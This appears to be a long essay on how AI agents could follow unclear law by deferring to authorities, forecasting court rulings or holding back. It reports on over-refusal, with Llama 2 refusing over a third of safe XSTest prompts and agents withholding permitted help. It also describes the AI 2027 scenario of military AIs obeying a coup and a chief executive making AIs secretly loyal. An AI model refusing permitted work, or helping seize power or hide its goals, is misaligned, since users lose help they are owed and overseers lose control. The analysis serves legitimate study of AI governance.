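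*Deference Realities* uses language models to classify the results of about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875, and finds no consistent link between the deference doctrine in force and how often agencies won. One explanation is that courts are too busy to review most agency decisions closely under any doctrine, and that judges who care about a case can find a way around whichever one applies. Agencies may also adopt bolder readings of the law when they expect deference, which would hide a real effect. The finding doesn't cover which judges ruled for agencies, so deference could have narrowed partisan gaps between judges even if agencies won no more often overall.

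### What carries over to machines

Judges' politics still affected their rulings, partly through the decision whether to defer. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the most conservative panels found a statute unambiguous 40 percent of the time when the agency's reading was liberal, against 19 percent for the most liberal panels. For conservative readings, the figures were 27 and 41 percent. Agencies won nearly 94 percent of the cases that reached the second step and just under 39 percent of those that ended at the first. An auditor who checked only whether an AI agent accepts a regulator's reading after deciding to defer could therefore miss most of the problem, because the agent's values could affect the trigger or the check on coverage earlier in the process.

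The size of the gaps does not carry over to an AI model. Judges have careers, reputations and party ties, while a model has whatever leanings its training produced, and these may be weaker or stronger. Judges also had help from lawyers. The agency's lawyers tell the court what the agency's reading is and why it covers the case, and opposing lawyers attack both claims. An AI agent would have to find the reading and decide whether it covers the case without that help.

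But researchers can test a model in a way they cannot test a judge. They could record how it reads 200 unclear rules, then tell it in one trial that a regulator agrees with its reading and in another that the regulator has adopted the opposite one. Suppose the model follows the regulator 98 percent of the time when they agree and 80 percent when they differ. The 18-point gap would measure how much the model's own view still affects its answers. That view may come from legal reasoning as well as values, so the test would show that the model failed to defer but not why.

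A developer might also try to enforce deference by having several different models check one another. Evidence from judges is divided on whether mixed groups help. Miles and Sunstein found that judges voted politically most often when all three on a panel were appointees of the same party, and much less on mixed panels. Barnett and colleagues found no such effect.

### Choosing the authority

Whoever writes the deference rule has to choose an authority, and that choice can favour one political side. Elinson and Gould (2022) argue that *Chevron* became a partisan issue because conservatives have many ways to deregulate while Congress is often gridlocked. A rule of always following US regulators might therefore help one party more than the other, even if the agent applied it perfectly.

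The choice also depends on which country's law applies. An agent may have a user in Ohio, a developer in California, servers in Ireland and a seller in Japan. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists each of these locations as a possible basis for deciding which law applies, but leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. A company free to choose would have a reason to pick the country whose courts suit it best.

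Courts have the best claim to be the authority, since their rulings settle disputes and judges must give public reasons. But courts are slow, and different courts can disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues raise another problem, that a single trial judge might change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. When the law is carried out by human officials, one judge's eccentric view spreads slowly and some officials resist it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

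Regulators know their field and can issue guidance before anyone has broken the law. But their readings can change after an election, and an agent that deferred to them would immediately change its conduct. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court criticised *Chevron* for requiring deference even to agencies that had changed their positions. For an AI, this instability may be acceptable, because voters can at least see who changed the rule and remove them.

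A developer can act faster than any regulator and give every copy of its agent the same reading of an unclear law. But deferring to the developer would bring back its values, which public law was meant to replace, and the developer may have a commercial interest in how the law is read. Publishing its readings would let outsiders criticise them, though the company would still not be a neutral judge.

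The user is the least suitable authority. Suppose a delivery company tells its AI agent to pay drivers as independent contractors, which would save the company the cost of overtime, and says it believes the law allows this. If the agent must accept that view, it will follow the law only when its user wants it to. It would become one of the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent, but with a legal excuse. An opinion from the company's lawyer deserves more weight, since lawyers risk discipline for dishonest advice, but the company still chose and paid the lawyer.

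The user can properly be an authority on some facts and permissions. For example, only the customer can say whether she consents to her agent using her account. The agent can accept her word on that without accepting her view on whether her consent is legally enough.

### When the president supplies the reading

Choosing which authority to defer to is hardest inside government. The US president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. Presidents usually leave this to the attorney general, who relies on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An executive order of February 2025 bars executive-branch employees from presenting as the US position any interpretation of law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

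O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that would sometimes refuse to follow a president's interpretation of the law, or whether this would intrude on the president's constitutional authority. They leave the question open, and both answers have serious drawbacks. If agents must accept the president's reading, a president could get them to monitor political opponents simply by producing a memo that calls it lawful. But if they may reject that reading, software can overrule an elected president, perhaps based on an interpretation that its developer trained into it.

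Courts often cannot settle disagreements over what a law means. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge. Government lawyers may then be the only people who have interpreted such a rule, and they work for the official whose conduct it limits.

A 2002 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel shows the danger. It defined physical pain as torture under a federal statute only if the pain matched that of serious injury, such as organ failure. The opinion was secret until 2004, when it leaked and Jack Goldsmith, then head of the office, withdrew it. An agent that deferred to the office in 2003 would have applied that definition to interrogations, and nobody outside the government could have challenged the opinion because the public did not know it existed.

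Raz suggests a possible limit on deference by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If a long sum contains whole numbers and a single decimal fraction, a whole-number answer is obviously wrong, though the error may be tiny. An error of thousands may be impossible to spot without redoing the sum. People can therefore reject an authority's clear mistakes while still deferring to it, but they cannot look for all its great mistakes without redoing its work.

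A government agent could follow the same principle by accepting the executive's reading unless it contradicts a court ruling or the plain words of a statute. It would reject a memo claiming that the president may cancel an election whose date Congress has fixed. But it might well accept the 2002 opinion, because the statute's term, "severe" pain, has no sharp boundary. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing agents to rely only on published opinions, so that courts, legislators and journalists could look for mistakes the agent misses.

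### The shop's login page again

The kettle-buying agent could defer to several authorities, but none of them gives it a good answer. It will buy the kettle if its rule is to defer to the customer, who thinks her permission is enough, and it will stop if its rule is to defer to the store. The customer can consent to an agent and the store can refuse to admit one, but the store has no special authority to say whether ignoring its refusal breaks the anti-hacking statute. Both are parties to the dispute, so choosing either as the authority decides the case.

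No regulator administers that statute the way the EPA administers the clean-air laws. The Justice Department enforces its criminal provisions, and under a 2022 policy it does not prosecute people for certain minor breaches of a website's terms alone, such as embellishing a dating profile. The policy covers whom the department will charge, but it does little to clarify what "without authorization" means and does not stop a store from suing.

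The remaining option is to defer to the courts, such as the Ninth Circuit in its August ruling on Perplexity's browser assistant. The court's description of the assistant as a tool might extend to an agent on its developer's servers, but the court's reliance on the assistant's use of the customer's browser suggests that the ruling does not. To decide whether the ruling covers its case, the agent would have to answer much of the legal question it was supposed to leave to the court.

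This difficulty is likely to be common. Once a country's highest court has clearly answered a question, competent lawyers mostly stop disagreeing about what the law is, and the case is no longer penumbral. An agent that follows such a ruling is obeying clear law. Deference helps most where a regulator or another public body has issued a usable reading that no court has yet tested. In those cases, deference can replace the agent's value judgment with the public body's, which people can identify and contest.

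Congress could give a regulator the power to decide when shopping agents may use a customer's account, which *Loper Bright* would allow, and the agents could then defer to the regulator's reading. Until then, an agent at the login page has no authority's reading to adopt. It could predict how a court would rule if someone brought the case, but it would be relying on its own prediction.

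## Predicting what a court would decide

The agent at the store's login page has no ruling to follow, but it could read the anti-hacking statute, the precedents and the judges' other opinions, estimate how the judges would decide if the store sued, and act on that estimate. O'Keefe and colleagues call this option "more intuitively appealing" than leaving an agent to its own legal judgment, because it ties the agent's decisions to a human authority. If it works, the judges' values, not the agent's, settle an unclear case. The estimate is also a factual claim that a later ruling can prove wrong.

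### Holmes's bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in "The Path of the Law" (1897) that law is about prediction. He told lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. For such a man, a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make him suffer if he does a certain thing.

The main objection, which Hart developed, is that prediction cannot describe what judges do. A judge who asks what the law requires wants a reason to rule one way or the other, not a forecast of her own ruling. Also, if law were only a prediction of rulings, the highest court could never be wrong about it. Hart compared the courts to the scorer in a game, who applies the same scoring rule as the players and can apply it wrongly, even though his decision stands.

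O'Keefe and colleagues liken the bad man to an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. But they say in a footnote that when the law is uncertain, people may be justified in acting on predictions of what a court would decide, even if such predictions do not define the law.

An agent that follows this advice must still make a different prediction from the bad man's. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a court would find the kettle purchase unlawful, but the store sues over only one such purchase in 10,000. The bad man sees a 0.006 percent chance of losing in court and buys the kettle. A law-following agent has to ignore how unlikely a lawsuit is and ask how a court would rule if it heard the case and knew the facts, so its estimate stays at 60 percent.

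### The Erie guess

US federal judges already make such predictions. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court hearing a dispute between citizens of different states must usually apply state law. If the state's courts have not settled a question, the federal judges predict how the state's highest court would decide it, a prediction lawyers call an *Erie* guess. The judges are supposed to put aside their own view of the best rule, as an AI system predicting a court's decision would have to.

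Some of these predictions prove wrong. In *Berrier v. Simplicity Manufacturing* (2009), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, had to apply the state's law on defective products to a riding mower that had injured a small child. It predicted that Pennsylvania's supreme court would adopt a newer test, and repeated the prediction two years later. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the Pennsylvania court declined to adopt it. For five years, the outcome of an injured person's case could depend on whether a federal or a state court heard it.

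Dolores Sloviter, a Third Circuit judge, acknowledged in a 1992 article that state courts had rejected a fair number of her court's guesses. An overall error rate is hard to calculate, because a state's highest court may never take up the question. If it mostly takes up questions that the federal judges seem to have got wrong, the guesses it reviews will also look worse than the rest. (Many states let federal judges send them the question instead, which replaces the guess with an answer.)

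### Forecasts of the Supreme Court

Most research on using AI to predict court decisions concerns the US Supreme Court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of the Court's material so that it would learn the sitting justices' preferences and legal commitments. The model correctly predicted 74 percent of the justices' votes and 82 percent of case outcomes for the term that began in October 2024.

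Stiglitz writes that crowds of people had consistently outperformed algorithms before this. In the following term, players of the online forecasting game FantasySCOTUS together still got 94.74 percent of cases right, according to the Civitas Institute. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one term may be easier to predict than another. Observers' predictions were especially good after oral argument, but an agent at a login page has no oral argument to draw on.

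Older systems did a little worse. A machine-learning model from Chicago-Kent College of Law was right about 70 percent of the time, according to a case study by Best Practice AI. Ruger and colleagues (2004) predicted outcomes for the term that began in 2002 with a statistical model based on six simple facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from. The model was right 75 percent of the time, while legal experts were right 59 percent of the time. A forecaster can evidently be right often without doing any legal reasoning.

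A program can predict Supreme Court decisions fairly well without looking at the case. The analyst Adam Feldman points out that the petitioner, the party that asks the Court to review a decision, has historically won at least 66 percent of the time. A program that always picked the petitioner would be right that often, so the fair measure of Stiglitz's model is its lead of about 16 points over such a program.

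Unanimous cases also raise the average accuracy. They made up 42 percent of the 2024–25 term, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. If Stiglitz's model predicted 95 percent of those correctly, it was right in only about 73 percent of the divided cases. Unanimous cases aren't necessarily easy, though, since lower courts have often disagreed about them.

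General-purpose models have done much worse on contested questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models that are now old on disputes that had divided judges. GPT-4o sided with the winning party 53.88 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 52.89 percent and Gemini 1.5 46.44 percent, about as often as a coin toss would.

### Outcomes the model already knows

Newer models appear to do far better. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, ten models answered the central legal question in 110 divided Supreme Court cases after reading only a summary of the facts. On average, their answers matched the Court's 90.88 percent of the time, compared with 57.27 percent for always giving the more common answer. The researchers attribute the high score mostly to memory, because the Court had decided all these cases by June 2025 and published its opinions.

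To make memory less useful in the study's main test, the researchers had each model predict an unnamed justice's answer from a profile. The profile was drawn from the justice's past opinions and included scores on fourteen scales, such as whether the justice favours a law's text or its purpose. Each case appeared twice, once with the author of the Court's opinion and once with the author of the dissent, so a model that only recalled the outcome would score exactly 50 percent. The models averaged 61.74 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71.21 percent. They averaged 83 percent on majority authors but only 41 percent on dissenters, which suggests that remembered outcomes still influenced their answers.

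Telling a model to forget the outcome does not reliably make it predict as if it did not know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models asked to ignore what they knew about past events with models that did not know about them, and found the instruction a poor substitute for actual ignorance.

The documents that researchers use can also reveal the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. They gave their models summaries drawn from the tribunal's judgments, which judges write after deciding who wins. Phrases such as "claimant failed to" can therefore reveal the result.

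Watson and colleagues scored their models by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. The best model scored 62.3 out of 100, while specialist law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51. But a model given only 200 suspect phrases also beat the students, with a score of 56.1. When the researchers removed those phrases and retrained the best model, it scored 61.6, so the remaining text also contained useful signals.

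Those other signals may include hidden leaks. An AI system picked the 200 phrases, and it agreed with a law professor on only 53 percent of a small sample. The summaries still contained facts that a judge had selected with the outcome in mind. An agent must work from the facts it can see before it acts, which nobody has yet sorted.

A cleaner test uses cases that no court has decided. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Developers had released all four models before that term, so the models could not have learned its outcomes in training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated their performance.

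National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published its forecasts before the ruling. It gave three commercial legal tools the papers in a case about police access to phone location data, and all three predicted the same result. A single case is weak evidence of accuracy, but regulators could ask developers to register thousands of forecasts before the rulings.

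### Three judges and a probability

Suppose the shopping agent's forecasts are as good as anyone's, and that it expects three appeals judges to hear the store's case. It estimates that each judge, independently of the others, has a 60 percent chance of finding the access unlawful. The store wins if all three judges agree with it or if exactly two do. If *p* is the chance for one judge, the chance of a majority is

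p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The forecast is therefore a 64.8 percent chance that the store wins. A majority is a little more likely than any single judge to favour the store, because the store can still win if one judge votes against it.

Judges read the same briefs and discuss the case, so their votes are not independent. Suppose the main uncertainty is whether the panel will treat *Power Ventures* or *Van Buren* as the closer precedent, with an even chance of each. Each judge has a 90 percent chance of siding with the store under *Power Ventures* and a 30 percent chance under *Van Buren*. Each judge's overall chance of siding with the store is still 60 percent, but the store's chance of winning a majority falls to 59.4 percent.

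Neither figure is enough to determine what the agent should do. A forecast of 64.8 percent means the purchase is probably unlawful, with a better than one in three chance that it is lawful. Someone must still choose how likely a breach must be before the agent refuses, and the judges whose votes it has forecast have not made that choice.

### Which court, and when

The forecast also depends on which court the agent is predicting. If each judge has the same independent 60 percent chance of ruling for the store, the store has a 60 percent chance of winning before a single trial judge, 64.8 percent before three appeals judges and 73.3 percent before nine Supreme Court justices. An agent that refuses when the store's chance of winning is above 70 percent would buy the kettle if its instructions named the appeals court but refuse if they named the Supreme Court.

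The Perplexity litigation shows that the choice of court can reverse the answer. In April 2026, an agent that looked to the trial court would have found an order against the company's shopping assistant, while an agent that correctly predicted the appeals court's decision would have concluded that the order would not survive. The convention in an Erie guess is to predict what the highest court would decide. For a federal statute, that is the Supreme Court, which may take years to hear the question or never hear it.

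The agent needs to know which court's decision to predict and as of what date. If it predicts how today's justices would rule, its conduct may change when one of them retires, even though nobody has amended the statute. If it predicts how the court would rule by the time a lawsuit reached it, the agent also has to guess who will win elections and whom the winners will appoint. Someone could fix both the court and the date in advance, and a legislature would have a better claim to do so than the agent or its developer.

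### Questions that courts won't answer

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent could use predictions of court decisions for government rules that are unlikely to reach a court. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, generally requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), members of Congress sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

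A military planning agent that literally predicted the outcome of such a lawsuit would predict a dismissal, but a dismissal for lack of standing doesn't make the bombing lawful. The same problem arises when an official has immunity, because a court may reject a claim for damages without deciding whether he broke the law.

The agent could instead imagine how a court would rule if it had to decide the question. The agent would have few rulings to learn from, and no later ruling would correct its mistakes. The less evidence it had of what real judges think, the more the imagined ruling would reflect the agent's own opinion.

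### What may count in a forecast

An accurate forecast can rest on bad grounds. An agent might predict that its user will win because the agent can bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, lie in court or persuade the president to grant a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude all of these tactics, since they affect the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. They compare this to a federal court making an Erie guess, which could not properly rely on a state's swing justice being easy to bribe.

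Judges' sympathies are harder to deal with. If judges favour sympathetic parties, as they did in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes case, an agent that predicted this accurately might treat the same login as lawful for a likeable customer and unlawful for an unpleasant one. Leaving sympathy out would make its predictions less accurate but closer to predictions of the law.

Excluding every value that influences judges would defeat the purpose of the forecast, which is to replace the agent's values with the judges'. Dworkin would include a judge's view of what is fair between a store and its customer, but a strict textualist would leave it out. Whoever designs the forecast has to take a side in that dispute.

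Some evidence suggests that a designer could avoid predictions that rely openly on a justice's politics with only a modest loss of accuracy. One of the fourteen scales in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* measures how conservative or liberal a justice is. Profiles with all fourteen scales raised accuracy by about 12 points over chance, and profiles without the political scale raised it by about 10. But the other scales may still carry political information, since a justice's attitude to government power often goes with her politics.

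### Forecasts that change the law

Thousands of agents using the same forecast could also affect what they are trying to predict. Suppose every shopping agent expects to lose in court and stops at the login page. A forecast of 64.8 percent would then have the effect of a ban, though no legislature had passed one. Stores would have nobody to sue, so courts might never decide whether the agents were right.

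If the agents all log in instead, millions of people may be shopping this way before a court hears the first case. Judges might then be reluctant to call it a crime, as the Ninth Circuit was in the Perplexity case.

Forecasts may also influence judges more directly. Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* reports that the lawyer Neal Katyal used an AI model to prepare for the Supreme Court's case on tariffs and said it predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". It also quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor calling the prediction of the Court's decisions "a very bad thing". A judge might depart from a forecast because she resents being predictable, or rely on it because she is overworked, and in either case the agent's prediction would have helped to produce the ruling.

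### The agent's own leanings

An agent can sincerely try to predict how judges will rule and still let its own views influence the forecast, as the law students in Farnsworth and colleagues' study did. A model is most at risk of this if it forecasts a judge's vote by working out how it would vote.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as though they were justices. The models' positions were much closer together than those of the 15 real justices, and most models agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees. An agent that predicted a court's decision by consulting its own opinion would therefore miss much of the difference between judges. Asking several models might not help, since the three models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* agreed with each other more than with the courts.

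Models can also err by overestimating how political judges are. In the test that Next Big Idea Club describes, a popular model read the briefs from every case in the 2024–25 term. It predicted unanimous decisions in 21 percent of cases, half the true figure, and 6–3 splits in 42 percent. The mistake was a false assumption about judges, perhaps learned from news coverage, and need not reflect any preference about who should win.

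An auditor can most easily separate the two kinds of error by looking at who benefits. Suppose a shopping company's model forecasts the outcomes of 500 disputes over access to websites and gets 100 wrong. If 50 of the errors favour the website and 50 favour the visitor, the model is unreliable but shows no general slant. If 80 favour the visitor, the company should suspect that its commercial interest, or some other leaning, has affected the forecasts. The auditor needs 500 rulings for this test, but courts have so far decided hardly any cases about AI agents that shop.

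## Refusing or holding back when the law is in doubt

In the shopping agent's forecast, the store had a 64.8 percent chance of winning in court. A developer can decide beforehand whether that is too much legal risk by giving the agent a conservative default, a fixed response to legal doubt. The simplest default is not to act.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. People do not comply perfectly with every law either, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply. So the developer needs to decide how much risk of breaking the law an agent may take, somewhere between none and any amount.

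### The ratio inside a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an act is unlawful, *B* the benefit of doing it if it is lawful, and *H* the harm of doing it if it is not. Holding back counts as zero. The expected value of acting is

(1 − p)B − pH

which is positive only when

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be three times the benefit, the agent should act only when the chance of a breach is below 25 percent. Conversely, a developer who tells an agent to refuse whenever that chance is 5 percent or more is treating the harm as 19 times the benefit (0.95 divided by 0.05), even if she has never thought about that number.

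With a forecast of 64.8 percent, buying the kettle is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 1.84 times the harm, *H*. The benefit is the few minutes the customer saves. The harm is that the store loses some control over its computers and the customer runs a small risk of liability. People who agree on all of that may still disagree about whether breaking the law is bad in itself, and if it is, *H* is higher. The kettle also arrives whether or not the purchase was lawful, so someone has to decide whether a benefit obtained unlawfully should reduce the harm.

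As with the trigger for flagging unclear cases, the agent makes these value judgments itself only if nobody else has set the ratio. Lawyers have long argued about such ratios in public. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

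However, using one ratio for everything works badly. Suppose an agent that manages a block of flats detects a gas leak behind a tenant's locked door, and there is a 10 percent chance that unlocking it would be trespass. An agent with a 5 percent limit would keep the door shut, although a trespass would do far less harm than an explosion. O'Keefe and colleagues make the related point that it is more important for an agent to obey the law against murder than the law against jaywalking. A developer could publish a different ratio for each type of law and each level of urgency. The agent would then have to classify the case, which leaves it some judgment but less than if it set the ratio.

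The threshold also depends on what counts as one act. If a job takes 20 steps and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being unlawful, the chance of at least one breach is 64 percent. To keep the risk for the whole job at 5 percent, the agent would have to refuse any step with a risk above about 0.26 percent. When the same legal doubt affects every step, the total risk is much lower because the steps are either all lawful or all unlawful.

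### How much doubt should help a defendant

Criminal law has its own default for doubtful statutes, the rule of lenity, which gives the defendant the benefit of the ambiguity. The rule helped Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit. Judges disagree about how ambiguous a statute must be before the rule applies, and two justices set out the opposing views in *Wooden v. United States* (2022).

One evening in 1997, William Wooden and three other men broke into a storage building in Georgia and went through the interior walls, stealing from ten units. Wooden pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. In 2014 a police officer saw guns in his house. His criminal record made it illegal for him to have them. The offence then carried at most ten years in prison, but at least fifteen for anyone with three earlier violent felonies committed on "occasions different from one another". The probation office recommended 21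 to 27 months before prosecutors asked for the longer sentence. The trial judge counted each storage unit as a separate occasion and sentenced Wooden to 188 months.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Wooden. Justice Kagan's majority opinion relied mainly on ordinary usage, since nobody would say that Wooden had burgled the building on ten occasions. Justice Gorsuch was less sure that the word "occasion" settled the case, and noted that every judge below had ruled against Wooden. He would have decided it by lenity, which in his view resolves any reasonable doubt about a penal law in favour of liberty. He argued that people should have fair warning of what the law punishes, and that only elected legislators should decide what to punish.

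Justice Kavanaugh answered that lenity applies only if a statute is still "grievously ambiguous" after a court has used every other tool of interpretation. He thought those tools almost always produce a best reading, so he expected lenity to matter "rarely if ever". He had already criticised judges for finding ambiguity inconsistently, and he said a looser test would make this worse. Gorsuch asked whether anyone whose home a sheriff had seized under a loosely written law would accept that the ambiguity was not "grievous".

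If a judge is 65 percent confident that a statute covers what the defendant did (an illustrative figure, since neither justice gave one), the remaining doubt is probably reasonable, so on Gorsuch's view the defendant should win. On Kavanaugh's view, the defendant should lose because the judge has found the best reading. According to the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, every federal appeals court has applied both standards. A developer who told an agent to "apply the rule of lenity" would therefore have left out the most important part of the instruction, which is how much doubt there must be before the rule applies.

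The law is stricter about doubts over facts than about doubts over its own meaning. SCOTUSblog's *Erlinger v. United States* records that in 2024 the Supreme Court required a unanimous jury to find beyond a reasonable doubt that earlier crimes happened on separate occasions. Gorsuch had asked in *Wooden* how judges could punish people without being equally certain that the law applied to the facts.

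Kavanaugh preferred to protect people who had no fair warning by using rules about their state of mind, such as requiring proof in some cases that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. AI agents could complicate that protection. An agent that records a 64.8 percent chance of a breach and then logs in has created evidence that a person or the agent itself knew of the risk. A developer worried about liability might prefer an agent that never made the estimate.

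### Legal risk on a tax return

US tax law has more than one threshold for doubtful legal claims. Suppose a taxpayer deducts the cost of a garden studio as a business expense and a court later disallows the deduction. She owes the tax with interest. She may also owe a penalty, typically 20 percent of the underpaid tax, depending on how strong her legal argument was when she filed.

Tax lawyers describe the strength of an argument by its chance of success, but most of their percentages are custom. Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a greater than 50 percent chance that the position would be upheld. They give no percentage for "substantial authority", which requires legal support that is substantial compared with the authorities on the other side. They place it below "more likely than not" and above "reasonable basis", which in turn must be significantly stronger than an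 argument that is merely not frivolous. Practitioners commonly put these two at about 40 and 20 percent, though their figures vary. (Another standard, a "realistic possibility" of success, did have an official figure of about one in three, until Congress replaced it for people who prepare tax returns in 2007.)

The formula converts each standard into a ratio of harm to benefit, which can be compared with the ratio for an agent that refuses at a 5 percent risk.

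| Standard | Chance of being right | Where the figure comes from | Harm as a multiple of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Custom | 0.25 |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Custom | 0.67 |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Treasury regulations | 1 |
| Refuse at a 5% risk | Over 95% | Invented for this example | 19 |

A taxpayer can thus avoid a penalty for a claim that was probably wrong. This tolerance suits tax because the government can easily correct the mistake by auditing her and collecting the money later. It would be a poor model for an agent asked to shut down a hospital's computers. The ratios in the last column only restate the standards in the formula's terms. The standards govern penalties, and nobody derived them from the formula.

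Two features of the tax penalty system would suit AI agents better than its percentages. When judging the strength of her position, a taxpayer may not count the chance that nobody will audit her return, and a law-following agent likewise should not count the chance that nobody will sue. A taxpayer can also usually avoid the penalty with only a reasonable basis for a doubtful position if she discloses it on her return, but she needs substantial authority if she does not disclose it. A developer could similarly let an agent take more legal risk if it identified itself and stated what it was doing, so that anyone who objected could stop it or go to court.

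### When holding back may break the law

The formula gives inaction a value of zero, which is wrong if inaction may also be illegal. Consider the firm that is required by a privacy statute to erase a customer's records and by a tax statute to keep them. Suppose exactly one option is lawful, and the firm's agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that erasing the records is unlawful. Keeping them then has a 60 percent chance of being unlawful. A rule against any act or omission with at least a 5 percent chance of being unlawful forbids both options. The same is true whenever the chance that erasing is unlawful is between 5 and 95 percent.

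The agent can still compare how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly erasing the records and wrongly keeping them are equally bad, it should erase them, since erasing is less likely to be unlawful. If wrongly erasing them is twice as bad, because nobody can recover them, it should erase them only when the chance that erasing is unlawful is below one third. The chance here is not that low, so the agent should keep the records, even though its view of the law has not changed.

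A developer might define caution as choosing whatever can be undone. The agent could let only the tax staff open the records, and erase them later if a court requires it. This is often sensible, but it isn't neutral, because the customer asked the firm to erase her data and now bears the risk that someone steals it. Law can also make some acts easier to undo. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting people cancel contracts that a lawless AI agent induced them to sign. This would reduce the harm of a wrong purchase, but it wouldn't make stolen records private again.

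In other cases a legislature has already chosen a default that favours action. US states require teachers to report child abuse when they have reasonable cause to suspect it, and protect people who report in good faith from liability. Legislators accepted investigations of some innocent families because they thought missing abuse was worse. If such a duty covered an AI tutor and a pupil wrote that she was afraid to go home, a general instruction to hold back when in doubt would keep the tutor silent in the kind of situation where the law is meant to make teachers report.

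Caution towards one party can be reckless towards another. When an agent is unsure whether the bedridden applicant counts as "unable to work", refusing protects public money and paying protects her. The Supreme Court has faced a similar choice over people already receiving benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before the state could stop someone's welfare payments, since a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. In both cases the Court weighed the person's hardship against the cost to the public, but it reached opposite defaults.

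An agent could follow either default without weighing anything as long as someone had told it which type of benefit was at stake, but the instruction to "be conservative" would not include that information.

### Military AIs that sit out a constitutional crisis

Holding back matters most when the agents are armed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. In one such coup, a president insists on commanding the military's AIs, whose developers have trained them to follow orders unless the orders are flagrantly illegal. Someone then invents an excuse that makes the coup less flagrantly illegal, and the AIs obey.

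*AI 2027* suggests two ways to train military AIs for "genuinely ambiguous constitutional crises". They could act on their best interpretation of the law, which would leave an enormous decision to their legal judgment. As a conservative default, they could instead stay out and leave the crisis to the human military.

Suppose a president loses an election, alleges fraud in three states and orders military AIs to seize the ballots. Lawyers disagree about whether an old emergency statute authorises this. An AI that obeys any order short of a flagrant crime would seize the ballots, while one that abstains when the law is unclear would leave them in place. Abstaining is much safer than obeying here, and it doesn't require the AI to decide who won the election.

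But suppose the president's human supporters go to seize the ballots themselves, and Congress orders the AIs to guard the ballots. The president's lawyers cite the same statute. If the AIs consider the law unclear and do nothing, the side with more armed people gets the ballots. A would-be dictator who could not get the AIs to help would still gain by creating enough legal doubt to keep them from defending anyone else.

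The effect of abstaining therefore depends on who has the remaining force. Abstaining returns the decision to human soldiers only if enough of them remain to make it. In the scenario, AI-controlled drones and robots may become stronger than the human army, and power would then depend on who controlled them. If the drones and robots held back after most soldiers had left the service, a small private militia might be the strongest force in the capital.

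An AI told to stay out of a legal dispute also needs to know which work it should continue. AIs that run a country's air defences cannot all stop working because two politicians claim the presidency. They could continue their existing duties and refuse new orders about the dispute. But an AI that guards the presidential palace would then be helping whichever claimant is already inside.

A legislature could reduce these problems by specifying the exceptions in advance. For example, military AIs might refuse any order to interfere with an election, whoever gives it, but still protect ballots and polling stations from armed attack. That default would favour the electoral process over any faction, a value judgment most citizens could accept before they knew who would lose.

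Some dangerous orders would not trigger a default of holding back when the law is in doubt. *AI 2027* describes a chief executive who orders AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. It says this would probably not even be illegal, and suggests training AI researchers not to help with secret attempts to change future AIs' goals. That restriction would have to come from a new law or from the developer's own values, because existing law may leave no doubt about such orders.

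### Refusals that protect nobody

A model that holds back too readily fails people with harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues tested for this in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Later models do much better. Anthropic reported that its 2025 Claude models refused well under one percent of harmless requests in its own tests.

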